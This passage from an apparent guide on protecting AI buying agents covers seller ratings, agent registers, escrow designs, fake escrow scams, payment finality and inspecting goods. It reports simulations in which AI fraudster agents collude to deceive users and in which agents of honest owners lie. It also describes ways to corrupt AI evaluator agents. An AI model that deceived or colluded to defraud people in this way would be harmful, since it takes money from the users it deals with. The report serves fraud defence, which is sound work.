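With the guarantee, the share of sales that were deceptive fell from about 13% to 3%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper also reports 131.6 deceptive listings per run in the ratings-only market, which seems inconsistent with the 13% figure given that every listed item sold. The guarantee did little when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices. Deceptive sales in that case were 8.0 per run with the guarantee and 9.8 without it.

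A bigger problem is that the buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all. Bad ratings didn't reduce sellers' sales, so cheating was always the most profitable choice in the ratings-only market. Lei and colleagues can't show how well ratings work when buyers avoid badly rated sellers. But bad ratings wouldn't reduce sales in a real market either if buyers' agents looked only at the price.

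### When several strangers vouch for a seller

A buyer who is unsure about a seller may ask other members of a chat group. One person can run many of the accounts that answer, and AI models make it easy to give each account its own writing style.

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them AI agents. The fraudsters could post, comment and send private messages, and they used 28 kinds of fraud, including fake products, investments and charities. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 17% of the users when they couldn't coordinate in private and 41% when they could. The share of their private conversations with users that ended in fraud rose from 35% to 60.2%.

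Accomplices left supportive comments on about 15% of the fraudulent posts. In 41% of cases, at least two fraudsters sent private messages to the same user. The rate was only 6% for fraudsters that ran on DeepSeek-V3, a less successful model.

The users in these runs relied on Qwen-2.5-32B, a fairly weak model even in 2025. When the researchers gave them DeepSeek-V3 instead, the share cheated by DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters fell from 11% to 1%. Current agents may well resist fraud better than either model. DeepSeek-R1's success rate as a fraudster also rose when conversations could run longer, from 10.8% with a limit of five rounds of messages to 60.2% with a limit of 40. This is a good reason to make an agent end a negotiation that drags on.

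Ren and colleagues also tried three defences against fraudsters using DeepSeek-V3:

| Defence | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users share warnings | 2% | 12.5% |

The monitor caught about three quarters of these fraudsters and banned no honest users. Sharing warnings worked almost as well when only half the users took part. But in a real market, fraudsters could also share false warnings.

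If an agent can't tell whether ten recommendations come from ten different people, it should count them as one. Accounts that opened in the same week, praise the same sellers or repeat the same phrases are probably run by the same person or group. A recommendation from someone the user knows is stronger evidence than all of these, as long as the agent confirms it through the user's own contacts.

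### Public registers of agents

If the counterparty is also an agent, the user's agent may be able to look it up in a public register. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such registers on blockchains, has been in use on Ethereum since January 2026. An identity register records each agent's number, payment wallet and a link to a file that describes its services. A reputation register stores feedback on agents. The standard also provides for a register of independent checks on agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found none in operation by mid-May.

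An entry proves that someone controls a particular digital key, without establishing who that person is or whether the agent works. The entry is also a token that its owner can sell, so an agent's number and past ratings can pass to a stranger. Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 agents on three blockchains:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
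| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The register stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this with another wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Ratings also have no fixed scale. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have pulled that average to zero.

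The standard's designers expect other services to filter the ratings before anyone relies on them, but few such services exist so far. The estimates of coordination are also uncertain, because the researchers grouped reviewers whose wallets were first funded from the same source, and unrelated people can share a source, such as an exchange. Even so, an agent shouldn't treat a high score in these registers as a reason to pay.

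Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of payment with each rating, using the median rating instead of the average, and limiting each owner's influence. *Anduin* (2026) describes a system that drops written ratings and scores sellers by the payments they have received through x402. A seller can still inflate this score by circulating money among its own wallets, so the system is designed to make that expensive.

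A score also doesn't indicate how much a buyer should risk. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an agent relying on a global score can lose any amount, because the score isn't tied to a limit. The paper instead bases the limit on how much honest agents are willing to risk on one another. Suppose three contacts whom a user trusts would each risk at most a total of $50 on a group of strangers. Even if a fraudster in the group creates a thousand fake members who vouch for each other, the user's agent would still risk at most $150 on the group.

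*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes linking every agent to a verified person. Other agents could then see, for example, that 50 positive reviews came from agents with the same owner. A fraudster would also find it harder to return under a new name, which would lower N in the formula above and make an honest record more valuable.

Verification identifies an agent's owner but doesn't show that the owner is honest. Its benefit comes after a fraud, when the victim can give the owner's name to the marketplace, the bank or the police. That may not help much if the owner lives abroad, has no money or only let the real fraudster use their documents for a fee. The agents of honest owners can also lie, as several did in Andon Labs' simulations.

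### Privacy and people without documents

Stricter identity checks seem to make fake accounts more expensive. In the University of Cambridge data, a phone verification cost $4.93 in Japan, about 19 times the US price. The researchers attribute the high price to photo-ID rules and the cost of SIM cards.

Identity checks also create new risks. A fraudster who receives a picture of someone's passport can use it to impersonate them in the next trade. An agent should never send identity documents in a chat, even if the seller offers theirs first. It's safer for the marketplace to check the document once and tell the other trader only that the check succeeded. Thieves would want to steal the documents the marketplace collects, so it should delete the copies it doesn't need.

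If an agent with a permanent identity pays on a public blockchain, a counterparty who connects that identity to a person can look up what that person has paid before. A seller who sees that a buyer's agent paid $290 for the last phone has little reason to accept $250 for this one. Using a new wallet for each trade would prevent this but would also hide the buyer's good record.

Some honest traders can't pass an identity check, for example because they are migrants without local papers, have lost their documents, or use a bank account in a relative's name. Many of them trade in informal markets because the better-protected ones won't accept them. An agent that refuses every unverified counterparty would shut them out of those markets too, but would still accept a fraudster with borrowed documents.

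If the agent can't verify a seller, it can offer terms that don't depend on trusting them, such as payment on inspection or a neutral escrow holder. For a small purchase, the user might accept the word of a mutual acquaintance, up to an amount they could afford to lose. None of these options requires the seller to show identity documents, and a seller who has the item can agree to at least one of them.

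## Choosing an escrow and recognising a fake one

Traders who use escrow have to trust the escrow holder instead of each other. The holder may be careless or dishonest, or may be just a fake website that the other trader built. An agent should therefore check the holder at least as carefully as it checks the other trader.

### Who holds the money

| Holder | Who can release the money | Who settles a dispute | Cost | How the holder could fail the traders |
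|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | The marketplace, usually when the buyer confirms or a deadline passes | The marketplace | Usually part of its commission | Favour the side that brings it more business |
| Licensed company | The company, under terms both sides accept | The company at first, then a court | A fee | Steal the money, or lose it to thieves |
| Trusted member of a chat group | That person | The same person | Whatever they charge | Disappear with the money, or side with an accomplice |
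| Program on a blockchain | Whoever its code names | Nobody, or an arbiter its code names | Network fees and any arbiter's fee | Contain a bug, or rely on a corrupt arbiter |

A large marketplace is unlikely to steal $100 because it would lose far more in future business, but it charges for the service. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) puts Amazon's fees at 6% to 25% of the price, though these also pay for a listing and access to customers.

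A licence puts a company under a regulator and makes it easier to sue, but it doesn't guarantee the money. In November 2025, thieves took $3.8 million of clients' money from Escrow Technologies, a licensed company in California. California DFPI's *Notice and Summary of Findings Pursuant to Financial Code Section 17621* (2025), from the state's financial regulator, describes the theft. A caller whose number matched the bank's warned a manager at the company about two suspicious transfers. She checked and found the company had sent no such transfers. The callers then gave her and a colleague instructions for "cancelling" others, and 35 real transfers went out that day. By early December only $500,000 in frozen funds had been verified, the company couldn't replace the rest, and the regulator moved to put a conservator in charge.

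Fraudsters use the same trick on private sellers, so a professional holder can fall for it too. A user can reduce this risk by leaving money with any holder for as short a time as possible.

In a chat group, the escrow holder is often an administrator or long-standing member. Suppose an administrator charges 2% and is holding $100 for each of 50 buyers. The administrator would earn $100 by completing the trades and $5,000 by disappearing with the deposits, so the small size of one trade doesn't protect the buyer.

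*Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies* (Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to stop an escrow holder from taking the money. The buyer, the seller and a mediator each get a digital key, and any two keys can move the payment. The traders can complete an undisputed sale without the mediator, and the mediator can't take anything alone. But if the mediator is secretly the seller, the seller has two keys and can take the payment. No escrow design can prevent this, because a mediator who can award the money to an honest seller can also award it to a dishonest one.

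A mediator can also refuse to settle a dispute until someone pays a bribe. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest making the mediator lock up a bond as large as the payment, or using a group of mediators that decides by majority vote. Each trader picks the same number of mediators, and both traders agree on one more to break ties. Setting this up is a lot of work for a purchase like a used phone, and a mediator chosen by the counterparty may still be an accomplice.

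### What each side gains by cheating

Suppose a phone is worth $130 to the buyer and $80 to the seller, and they agree on a price of $100. If both are honest, the buyer gains $30 and the seller gains $20. (A 25% commission would cost the seller $25, so the trade would no longer be worthwhile at that price.) The table shows what a cheat ends up with instead:

| Arrangement | Seller who doesn't ship | Buyer who keeps the phone and withholds the money |
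|---|---|---|
| No escrow | +$100, if the buyer paid first | +$130, if the seller shipped first |
| Escrow that only the buyer can release | $0 | +$30 |
| The same escrow with deposits | −$200 | −$70 |

The second row is the simple escrow that Genovese, Loregian and Palombi (2021) analyse in *Escrows are optics*. The buyer puts $100 into a vault. Only the buyer can release the money, and only to the seller. The seller therefore gets nothing if they don't ship, but the buyer can't get the money back by refusing to release it.

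However, once the phone has arrived, the buyer also gains nothing by releasing the money. The $100 is gone either way, so their gain is $30 whatever they do. The seller gains $20 if the buyer releases the money and loses $80 otherwise. Genovese and colleagues assume that neither side acts out of spite, but a buyer who simply forgot to release the money would cause the seller the same loss. An agent may never release it if it treats its task as finished when the phone arrives.

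After receiving the phone, the buyer could also use the button to demand money, promising to release the $100 only if the seller first sends $60. If the buyer keeps this promise, a seller who pays loses $40 instead of $80. The buyer loses nothing by withholding the $100, so the seller has to take the threat seriously.

Ratings give a buyer who wants to trade again under the same name a reason to release the money. A deadline can help too. If the money goes to the seller after three days without a complaint, a dishonest buyer has to make a false complaint instead of staying silent. An honest buyer's agent then has to complain within those three days if the phone doesn't come.

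Some escrows instead let the buyer reclaim the money when the hold expires. Coinbase and the online shopping company Shopify introduced one in 2025, according to *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026). This protects a buyer whose seller vanishes, but a buyer who already has the goods could also wait and reclaim the money, so the payment has to be collected before the hold expires. The paper adapts this kind of escrow for agents that buy from online businesses. It is little use to two strangers in a chat group because the business's order system has to connect to it.

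#### Adding deposits

A refundable deposit gives the buyer something to lose. *Safe Remote Purchases*, in the documentation for the blockchain programming language Vyper, includes an example contract in which the buyer and seller each lock up twice the price, or $200 each for the $100 phone. The buyer's $200 covers the price and a $100 deposit, while the seller's is all deposit. When the buyer confirms delivery, the buyer gets $100 back and the seller gets $300.

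A buyer who keeps the phone and never confirms now loses $70 overall, whereas an honest buyer gains $30. A seller who never ships loses the $200 deposit if the buyer refuses to confirm. According to the documentation, the code is for learning and needs thorough testing before anyone uses it with real money.

### How deposits can be used for extortion

Deposits also give each side a way to threaten the other. Goharshady shows this with a similar contract, in which the buyer of a phone locks up $200 and the seller $100. After the delivery deadline, each declares whether the phone arrived. If they agree, the contract pays out accordingly. If they disagree, it destroys all the money, which is supposed to make both tell the truth.

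A dishonest seller can ship nothing and be the first to declare that the phone arrived. The blockchain makes this declaration public and final. The buyer can tell the truth and lose $200, or agree with the lie, get the deposit back and lose only $100. A buyer who cares only about money will agree, and the seller makes $100, the same as without escrow.

A buyer can do the same by receiving the phone and being the first to declare that it never came. The seller loses the $80 phone either way, and gets their deposit back only if they agree.

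Keeping the declarations secret until both are in doesn't solve the problem, because the extortionist wants the other side to know what they will declare. The seller could lock $1,000 in a second program that returns it only if the seller declared that the phone arrived. The buyer can read that program and see that the seller won't back down. Goharshady extends this argument to any escrow program for physical goods that involves no third party, under some basic assumptions about how an escrow works. If both sides care only about their own money, the seller can always extort the buyer.

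The proof doesn't cover a buyer who would rather lose $200 than let a fraudster have $100. Goharshady calls this irrational, but a user can give an agent that rule by telling it never to confirm delivery of something that hasn't arrived. Sellers who know the agent will obey can only lose their own deposit by trying extortion. Those who don't know may try it anyway, and the user then loses $200. An agent told to minimise its losses would give in every time.

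In this example, a deposit raises the amount a buyer has at risk from $100 to $200. Someone who would struggle to replace that money is easier to threaten, so deposits suit traders who can afford to lose them.

### Using an arbiter only for disputes

An arbiter can remove much of the opportunity for extortion. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) describes an escrow in which the buyer locks up $100 for a phone and the seller ships it. To dispute the delivery, the buyer must also bet a further sum. The seller can then give up or match the bet, and an arbiter decides only if the seller matches it. The winner receives the $100 and their own bet back, and the loser's bet pays the arbiter.

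Suppose each bet is $100 and the arbiter gets 10% of cases wrong. A buyer who has the phone and lies about it has a 10% chance of keeping it for free, a gain of $130, and a 90% chance of losing $200 but keeping the $130 phone, a loss of $70. On average, the buyer loses $50 by lying, compared with a $30 gain from an honest trade.

A seller who shipped nothing loses $80 on average by fighting the dispute, so they do better by giving up. An honest seller who fights a false dispute breaks even on average, which is better than losing the phone without being paid.

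The bet has to be large enough to discourage liars but small enough for honest people to risk. If the arbiter is wrong 10% of the time, any bet between about $11 and $900 works. At 40%, the range shrinks to between $67 and $150, and at 50% no bet works. An arbiter choosing between two sets of forged photos might be wrong close to 50% of the time, and one who works for the fraudster will rule wrongly whenever the fraudster needs it.

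*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compared this contract with one that uses deposits and no arbiter. Without an arbiter, a seller could use a binding threat to make the buyer dispute an item that had arrived, and the buyer then lost the deposit. The seller gained no money from this, so the attack requires some malice. The same kind of threat didn't work against the contract with an arbiter.

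Some systems for trade between agents use another AI agent as the arbiter. In the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), an evaluator agent judges the work before the program releases the money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists several ways to corrupt the evaluation. The seller can bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker can also register many evaluators to make it more likely that one is assigned, or insert a malicious one while the assignment is still going through.

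Xiong and colleagues found that every ACP job settles through a single shared escrow program, which takes out platform and evaluator fees before paying the seller. A serious bug in that program could affect all jobs at once.

Users also shouldn't assume that a payment authorised through AP2 is in escrow. *SoK* describes AP2 as supporting escrow, but *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that AP2's mandates only prove what the user authorised and don't define escrow, refunds or dispute resolution. The paper proposes a separate system for these. Until a marketplace explains who holds the money and when it moves, an agent should treat an AP2 payment as an ordinary one.

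### Why a program can check a token but not a phone

A blockchain program can read what is on its own blockchain and what people send to it. A token transfer changes the blockchain's records, so the program can confirm the exact amount and recipient. It can also swap one token for another so that either both transfers happen or neither does.

A program can check some digital goods too. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a scheme in which the seller publishes a hash of a file before the sale, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer complains, the program computes the hash of what the seller sent and compares it with the published one. Whoever lied loses their deposit. This works only if the buyer already knows the hash of the right file, since a seller could otherwise publish the hash of a worthless one.

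No comparable check exists for a phone. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest locking physical goods in a box that opens with a digital key, and selling the key. The escrow program could verify the key, but somebody would still have to confirm that the phone was in the box and worked. Similarly, a courier's tracking number can show that a parcel arrived, but not that the phone was in it.

The diagrams in *Escrows are optics* show the same gap. Genovese and colleagues split the payment into two steps, one into the vault and one out of it, with the delivery between them. Anyone can verify both steps on the blockchain, but the delivery appears only as a message from the buyer, which the program must accept without verification.

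A blockchain program can't check a bank account either. When someone sells stablecoins for a bank transfer, the program can hold the tokens, but a person, a bank or an exchange has to confirm that the transfer arrived. Escrow stops the seller from taking the tokens back, but the seller can still deny having received the money. An exchange that holds the tokens can ask both traders for bank records, whereas a program with no arbiter can't resolve the dispute.

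### Guarantee services on Telegram

Guarantee services offer escrow on an industrial scale in chat groups on the messaging app Telegram, largely in Chinese. According to the security company Flare, vendors pay the operator a substantial deposit to advertise under its brand. The operator holds each buyer's money, releases it when the buyer confirms delivery and rules on disputes. It earns money from transaction fees and advertising.

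Many of the customers are criminals. The US Treasury says one of these services, Xinbi Guarantee, provides escrow to scam operators, money launderers and cybercrime syndicates. Xinbi has processed at least $24 billion since 2022, according to a blockchain analysis firm cited in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026).

These sums suggest that escrow can work even between people who have good reason to distrust each other and can't go to court. The sums don't show how often the operators cheat, and some of the money comes from laundering, where no goods change hands.

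An honest trader who uses such a service also risks receiving stolen money, which could lead a bank to freeze the trader's account. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* describes the operators' checks on customers as minimal. In September, US authorities imposed sanctions on Xinbi, seized $52.8 million from 52 connected wallets and obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels. A trader with money in a seized wallet would have to try to recover it from the government that seized it.

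The operators also change names. Telegram banned thousands of channels belonging to Huione Guarantee in 2025, and Huione announced that the marketplace was closing. RUSI, a British security think tank, says the closure was closer to a rebranding, since Huione owned a significant stake in Tudou Guarantee, where merchants were encouraged to go. Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before closing in early 2026. CertiK's *In-Depth Research on the Telegram Escrow Market* traces the succession from Huione to Tudou and then Xinbi. An operator that can take its customers to a new name has less to lose by ruining the old one. An agent should refuse these services no matter how large a deposit their vendors have paid.

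### How a fake escrow works

In a fake escrow, the fraudster controls the supposedly neutral holder. The fraud usually goes something like this:

1. The counterparty suggests using escrow, often for the victim's protection.
2. They send a link to a service, or an email that seems to come from a well-known company.
3. The service's website displays a licence number, security seals and good reviews.
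4. A buyer sends the money. A seller sees a notice that the money has arrived, and ships the goods.
5. The service may then demand a fee or tax before it will release anything.
6. The counterparty and the website disappear.

A scammer's suggestion to use a particular escrow site works because it sounds like something an honest person would say. *How does a fraudulent escrow site defraud buyers?*, a guide from Escrow.com, describes how a seller may respond to a suspicious buyer by thanking them for discovering that the site is fraudulent and recommending another, which is also fake. An agent might take the thanks as a sign of honesty. In *How does a fraudulent escrow site defraud sellers?*, the buyer recommends the fake site and claims to be comfortable only with escrow.

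Some fraudsters use a well-known company's name without building a fake website. *Internet Escrow Scams*, from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, gives the example of "Jenna", who wants a cheap laptop. The seller says that eBay will hold her money while she tries it. She then gets an email with eBay's logo, telling her to buy eBay gift cards and reply with the codes. She notices that the sender's address ends in ebay01.net and stops. An agent that has the company's real address can compare the sender's address with it every time.

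Fraudsters also copy real licences. In 2018, a website imitating the car-shopping site Edmunds.com offered escrow to people contacted through the classified advertising site Craigslist. It used a licence number that belonged to Escrow.com, according to the California Department of Business Oversight's *Entity fraudulently purporting to be Edmunds.com offering escrow services* (2018). A year later, a service called StableWallet used the same number and Escrow.com's address on a forged licence, according to the department's *“StableWallet California Inc.” fraudulently offering escrow services* (2019). An agent that looked up only the number would have found a valid licence both times.

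This still happens. California DFPI's *DFPI Monthly Bulletin* (2025) warned in December of four websites posing as All Points Escrow, a real licensed company.

Scammers can demand a fee even when the victim is the seller. California DBO's *All Net Escrow* (2013) describes calls to Californians who owned timeshares in Mexico. The callers claimed to have found buyers, then told the owners to send money to a Mexican bank account to finalise the sale. An unlicensed company called All Net Escrow offered the escrow service.

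A real escrow service can deduct its fee from the money it holds, so an agent should never send money to get money released. This should be a fixed rule, because agents easily mistake such fees for the next step of the task, as one did in *ScamWorld*.

In currency exchange, the fraudster may copy the whole trading board, including its escrow. *Characterizing Cryptocurrency Exchange Scams* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,595 fraudulent web addresses and more than 300 fake apps aimed at users of cryptocurrency exchanges. Of the addresses, 211 targeted LocalBitcoins and 75 targeted Paxful, both boards for person-to-person trade. These figures are from 2019, and not all the sites offered a fake escrow. More than 60% of the addresses weren't publicly known as scams, so an agent that relied on a public blocklist would have missed most of them.

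### Checks an agent can make

Fraudsters can easily pass some of the checks that official advice recommends. Older guidance from the FTC suggests checking an unfamiliar service's website, calling its customer service line and reading its terms, but a fraudster can write the terms and answer the phone. The Consumer Action Handbook's *Online Auctions and Sellers*, US government advice from 2008, treats grammar mistakes as a warning sign, but fraudsters can now use language models to write websites without them.

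The handbook's other advice, to be wary of a seller who insists on a particular escrow service, is still good. An agent can turn it into four checks:

| Check | What it stops | Where it fails in a country without a register |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the service from the user's own list | A service the counterparty invented | The user may not know any trustworthy service |
| Get its address from an independent source | A copy of a real service's website | No official source gives the address, and search results may include fakes |
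| Look it up in the regulator's register | A company with no licence | There is nothing to look up, and a foreign licence may not cover the trade |
| Refuse every link from the counterparty | Copied websites and phishing | It still works, but the agent has to find a service some other way |

When using a register, the agent should compare the company's name, address and website as well as the licence number. California's real estate regulator, the DRE, warns that thieves can easily find a licensee's name and number and pose as that person. The agent or its user should therefore contact the company through details in the register and ask whether it has opened this escrow. If the register lists no website or phone number, a match proves only that a company of that name exists.

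The agent should also check the payment details. Escrow.com says a real escrow company asks for a bank transfer to its own account, while the Minnesota Attorney General's Office advises against wire transfers in general because they are hard to recover. Both warn against sending money to an individual. An account in a company's name is reassuring only if the agent already knows the company is real. The user can then add that account to the list of approved payees.

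If both traders' agents insist on choosing the escrow service, they will never agree. Instead, each could bring a list of services its user has already approved, and they could use one that appears on both lists. An honest counterparty may prefer a particular service but has little reason to reject every well-known alternative. If the counterparty does reject them all, the agent should end the negotiation.

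In a country without a register, a user might ask their bank, or people they know, which escrow services they have used. This is weaker evidence than a licence, and a good record with small sums is little evidence of what the holder would do with $5,000. The user may also be unable to sue a foreign company from there, even if its licence is real. If they can't find an escrow holder they have good reason to trust, they should inspect the phone and pay in person, or not buy it.

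## Confirming payment and delivery before giving anything up

Someone still has to decide whether the counterparty has paid or delivered, even when a trustworthy escrow holder or marketplace has the money. A good rule is to accept evidence only from a source the counterparty doesn't control. This rules out screenshots of transfers, text messages and forwarded bank emails, which the counterparty could have faked. The agent can accept a credit it sees in the user's own account, although a bank may still reverse it later.

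Some evidence is harder to classify. On an exchange board, the exchange marks an order "paid" when the buyer presses a button, so the notice is only the buyer's word. A seller's tracking number is weak evidence until the agent looks it up on the courier's own website, and even then it may show only that the seller has printed a label. When a payment comes in stablecoins, the agent has to check the token's address on the blockchain as well as the amount, because anyone can create a worthless token with the same name as a real one.

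Fraudsters also offer reasons why the independent evidence is missing. *How to Avoid Crypto P2P Scams*, by the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, warns of buyers who promise that their payment will show up once the seller has released the tokens. An agent could find this plausible, since a real escrow also holds money until a condition is met. Under the rule, the agent doesn't need to judge the excuse, because it keeps the tokens whenever the money isn't in the account.

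Software can enforce this rule. The program that releases the tokens or prints the shipping label can check the bank account itself and act only after it finds a matching credit, so a buyer who tricks the model into believing they have paid still gets nothing.

### When a payment becomes final

According to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a bank transfer has two parts, clearing, when the banks exchange information about the payment, and settlement, when the money moves between them. An account may list a payment as pending before it settles, and a seller who hands over a phone at that point has relied on that information before receiving the money.

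Settlement isn't always the end either, because some systems let the payer dispute a payment long afterwards:

| Method | When the money arrives | Who can undo it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Usually some days after the sale | The buyer, through their bank, generally for 120 days and sometimes for up to 540 |
| Ordinary US bank transfer (ACH) | At settlement, often a day or more later | The banks, for example if a thief sent it |
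| Wire transfer | Often the same day | Typically nobody |
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | Not the payer |
| Payment app such as Zelle | Within minutes | The payer, but only if the recipient hasn't enrolled |
| Cash | When it changes hands | Nobody |
| Stablecoin | Within minutes | Nobody, though some issuers can freeze tokens |

The time limits for cards come from *Dispute timeframes*, published by the card payment processor Adyen. The count may not start on the day of the sale. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* describes a rule for sellers that go bankrupt, under which the 120 days run from the last date the buyer expected the goods. Under that rule, a buyer who paid in January for something due on 1 June could dispute the charge until late September. A private seller can't sensibly wait that long before shipping a phone.

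Instant transfers suit sellers much better. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, settles payments within seconds, and participating banks must make the money available to the recipient immediately. *FedNow a payment rail is born*, from the US law firm McGlinchey, says these payments are irrevocable. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid online payment and wire transfer scams and fraud* warns customers that they typically can't cancel or reverse a wire either.

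Zelle is a US service for sending money between bank accounts. Its *Help Center* says that payers can cancel a payment only if the recipient hasn't enrolled yet. Zelle offers buyers no purchase protection, and suggests a credit card to anyone who isn't sure they will get what they paid for. These features favor the seller over the buyer. If two strangers can't agree on a payment method, they can use a marketplace that holds the payment, or meet in person.

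A payment that the payer can't cancel may still cause trouble for the seller if the payer was a thief. Under US rules, the account's owner can report an unauthorised electronic transfer until 60 days after the bank sends the statement listing it, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. With monthly statements, that can be about three months after the sale. The bank must investigate the report promptly and correct the error. These rules cover payment apps, and they also protect an owner tricked by a fraudster into revealing a login. Whether the seller loses the money depends on the banks and the payment system, but the seller may at least face questions or a frozen account.

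The US rules on unauthorised transfers don't help people who were deceived into sending the money themselves. Zelle (2026) does require refunds for some scams in which the fraudster poses as someone else. In the UK, banks must refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim for transfers through the two main domestic systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* points out that it's unclear whether the UK rule applies when the fraudster deceived an agent instead of its user. An agent should therefore assume that any payment it can't cancel won't be recovered.

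Rules differ by payment method and are changing. Dautner (2026), in *Nacha’s fraud rules land*, reports that every party to an ACH transfer in the US must now actively watch for fraud. The requirement doesn't make a payment final any sooner, and a bank may delay a transfer it finds suspicious. New UK rules on stablecoins don't take effect until October 2027, according to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026), so traders can't rely on them yet.

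### Selling 500 stablecoins for pesos

Suppose a user sells 500 dollar-pegged stablecoins on an exchange board for 18 pesos each, so the buyer owes 9,000 pesos. The exchange holds the tokens until the user presses the release button. The agent can read the user's bank account but can't send money from it.

Protection starts before the order, with the user's advertisement, which limits payment to instant bank transfers from an account in the buyer's own name. Binance recommends choosing payment methods without chargebacks and stating in the terms that third-party payments aren't welcome. When a buyer opens an order, the agent saves the name that the exchange has verified, in this case Ana Torres.

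Ana marks the order as paid and posts a receipt. The agent ignores both and makes four checks in the user's account:

| Check | What the agent looks for | What it does if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A new credit of exactly 9,000 pesos that no other order has used | Keeps the tokens, waits until the order's deadline and then opens a dispute; sends no "excess" back to the buyer |
| Payer's name | Ana Torres | Keeps the tokens, opens a dispute and has the user return the money only to the account it came from |
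| Final settlement | A completed instant transfer | Waits if the payment is pending; opens a dispute if the buyer used a reversible method |
| No third-party payer | One payment, with nothing to suggest that the payer is buying something else | Treats it like a wrong name |

The agent checks the payment amount first because it is the easiest detail to check and exposes most forged receipts. Binance notes that some payment methods take a while, so a missing payment isn't proof of fraud. Waiting for the payment to arrive delays an honest buyer a little.

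Names are harder to check than amounts because the bank might show "A TORRES M" or the name of Ana's business. In these cases, the agent should ask the user instead of guessing. If the bank shows no name at all, the agent can't check it, and the user needs a different bank or payment method for this kind of trade.

The last check matters because a matching name doesn't rule out a third-party payment. A fraudster may have opened the exchange account with Ana's documents and then persuaded the real Ana to send 9,000 pesos for a phone. A payment note such as "for the iPhone" would reveal this, but a careful fraudster would tell her what to write.

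The help pages of two trading services on Telegram suggest ways to strengthen this check. Wallet's *Secure Your Trading Experience* recommends asking the buyer to put the trade number in the transfer's comment. A deceived phone buyer would probably copy a bare number, thinking it was her phone order number. A comment that mentioned cryptocurrency might alert her, but BingX has warned that it could also lead a bank to freeze the account.

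Crypto Bot's *Common scamming tactics* suggests asking the counterparty for a photo of the payment card in front of the open trade, or a video of the trade and the transfer. Neither meets the basic rule, because the counterparty supplies the evidence.

If all four checks pass, the user releases the tokens. Revolut, a financial technology company, describes the two main risks that remain. The buyer may falsely dispute a genuine sale, or the money may be stolen. The agent can't detect either one by checking the account on the day of the trade.

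If the payment is reversed after the release, the user loses both the tokens and the pesos. If the user usually earns 1% on such trades, a successful trade earns $5 and a reversed one loses about $495, so the trades lose money overall if more than one in 100 is reversed. Receiving the pesos in a separate account won't prevent reversals, but it limits how much of the user's other money a freeze can block.

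### Checking goods

An agent can find out nearly everything about a peso payment from a bank record. For a phone, it has only photos, messages and a tracking page, and a person has to do the rest:

| Method | What it shows | What it can miss | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection in person | The item exists and works that day | Hidden faults, or that the item is stolen | Go there and test it |
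| Live video | The seller seems to have the item | Faults off camera, or a different item in the parcel | Watch, and make unexpected requests |
| Tracked delivery | A parcel reached an address | What is in the parcel | Open it before the agent confirms anything |
| Payment on receipt | The buyer pays nothing if nothing comes | The contents, if the courier wants the money first | Be at home, and open the parcel before paying if the courier allows it |

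Inspection in person is the best of these for both sides, especially with an instant transfer. The buyer tests the phone and sends the money, and the seller keeps the phone until their own bank shows the payment, so neither has to rely on the other for more than a few seconds.

The agent can prepare for the meeting by comparing the phone's serial number with the one in the listing and writing a short list of things to try, such as charging the phone, making a call and checking that the previous owner's account no longer locks it. It should then ask the user for the result of each test, because a user who feels rushed or uncomfortable with a stranger may answer yes to "Is the phone OK?" without checking properly.

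Live video is useful when the seller is too far away to visit. The buyer can ask the seller to write a word the buyer chooses on paper and hold it next to the switched-on phone. A recorded clip is no better than a photo, and as video generators improve, even live video will become weaker evidence for expensive goods. Video also can't show that the seller will post the phone afterwards, so the buyer should also use a payment that the marketplace holds until delivery.

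Buyers often film themselves opening an expensive parcel as evidence for a dispute. This is worth doing, but the rule about evidence applies to buyers too. The seller doesn't control the film and can't tell whether the buyer had already opened and resealed the parcel.

With all four methods, the agent should not press the "received" button until the user reports that the item has arrived and passed inspection, because on many marketplaces pressing it releases the payment to the seller.

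### Three simulated markets of 100 agents

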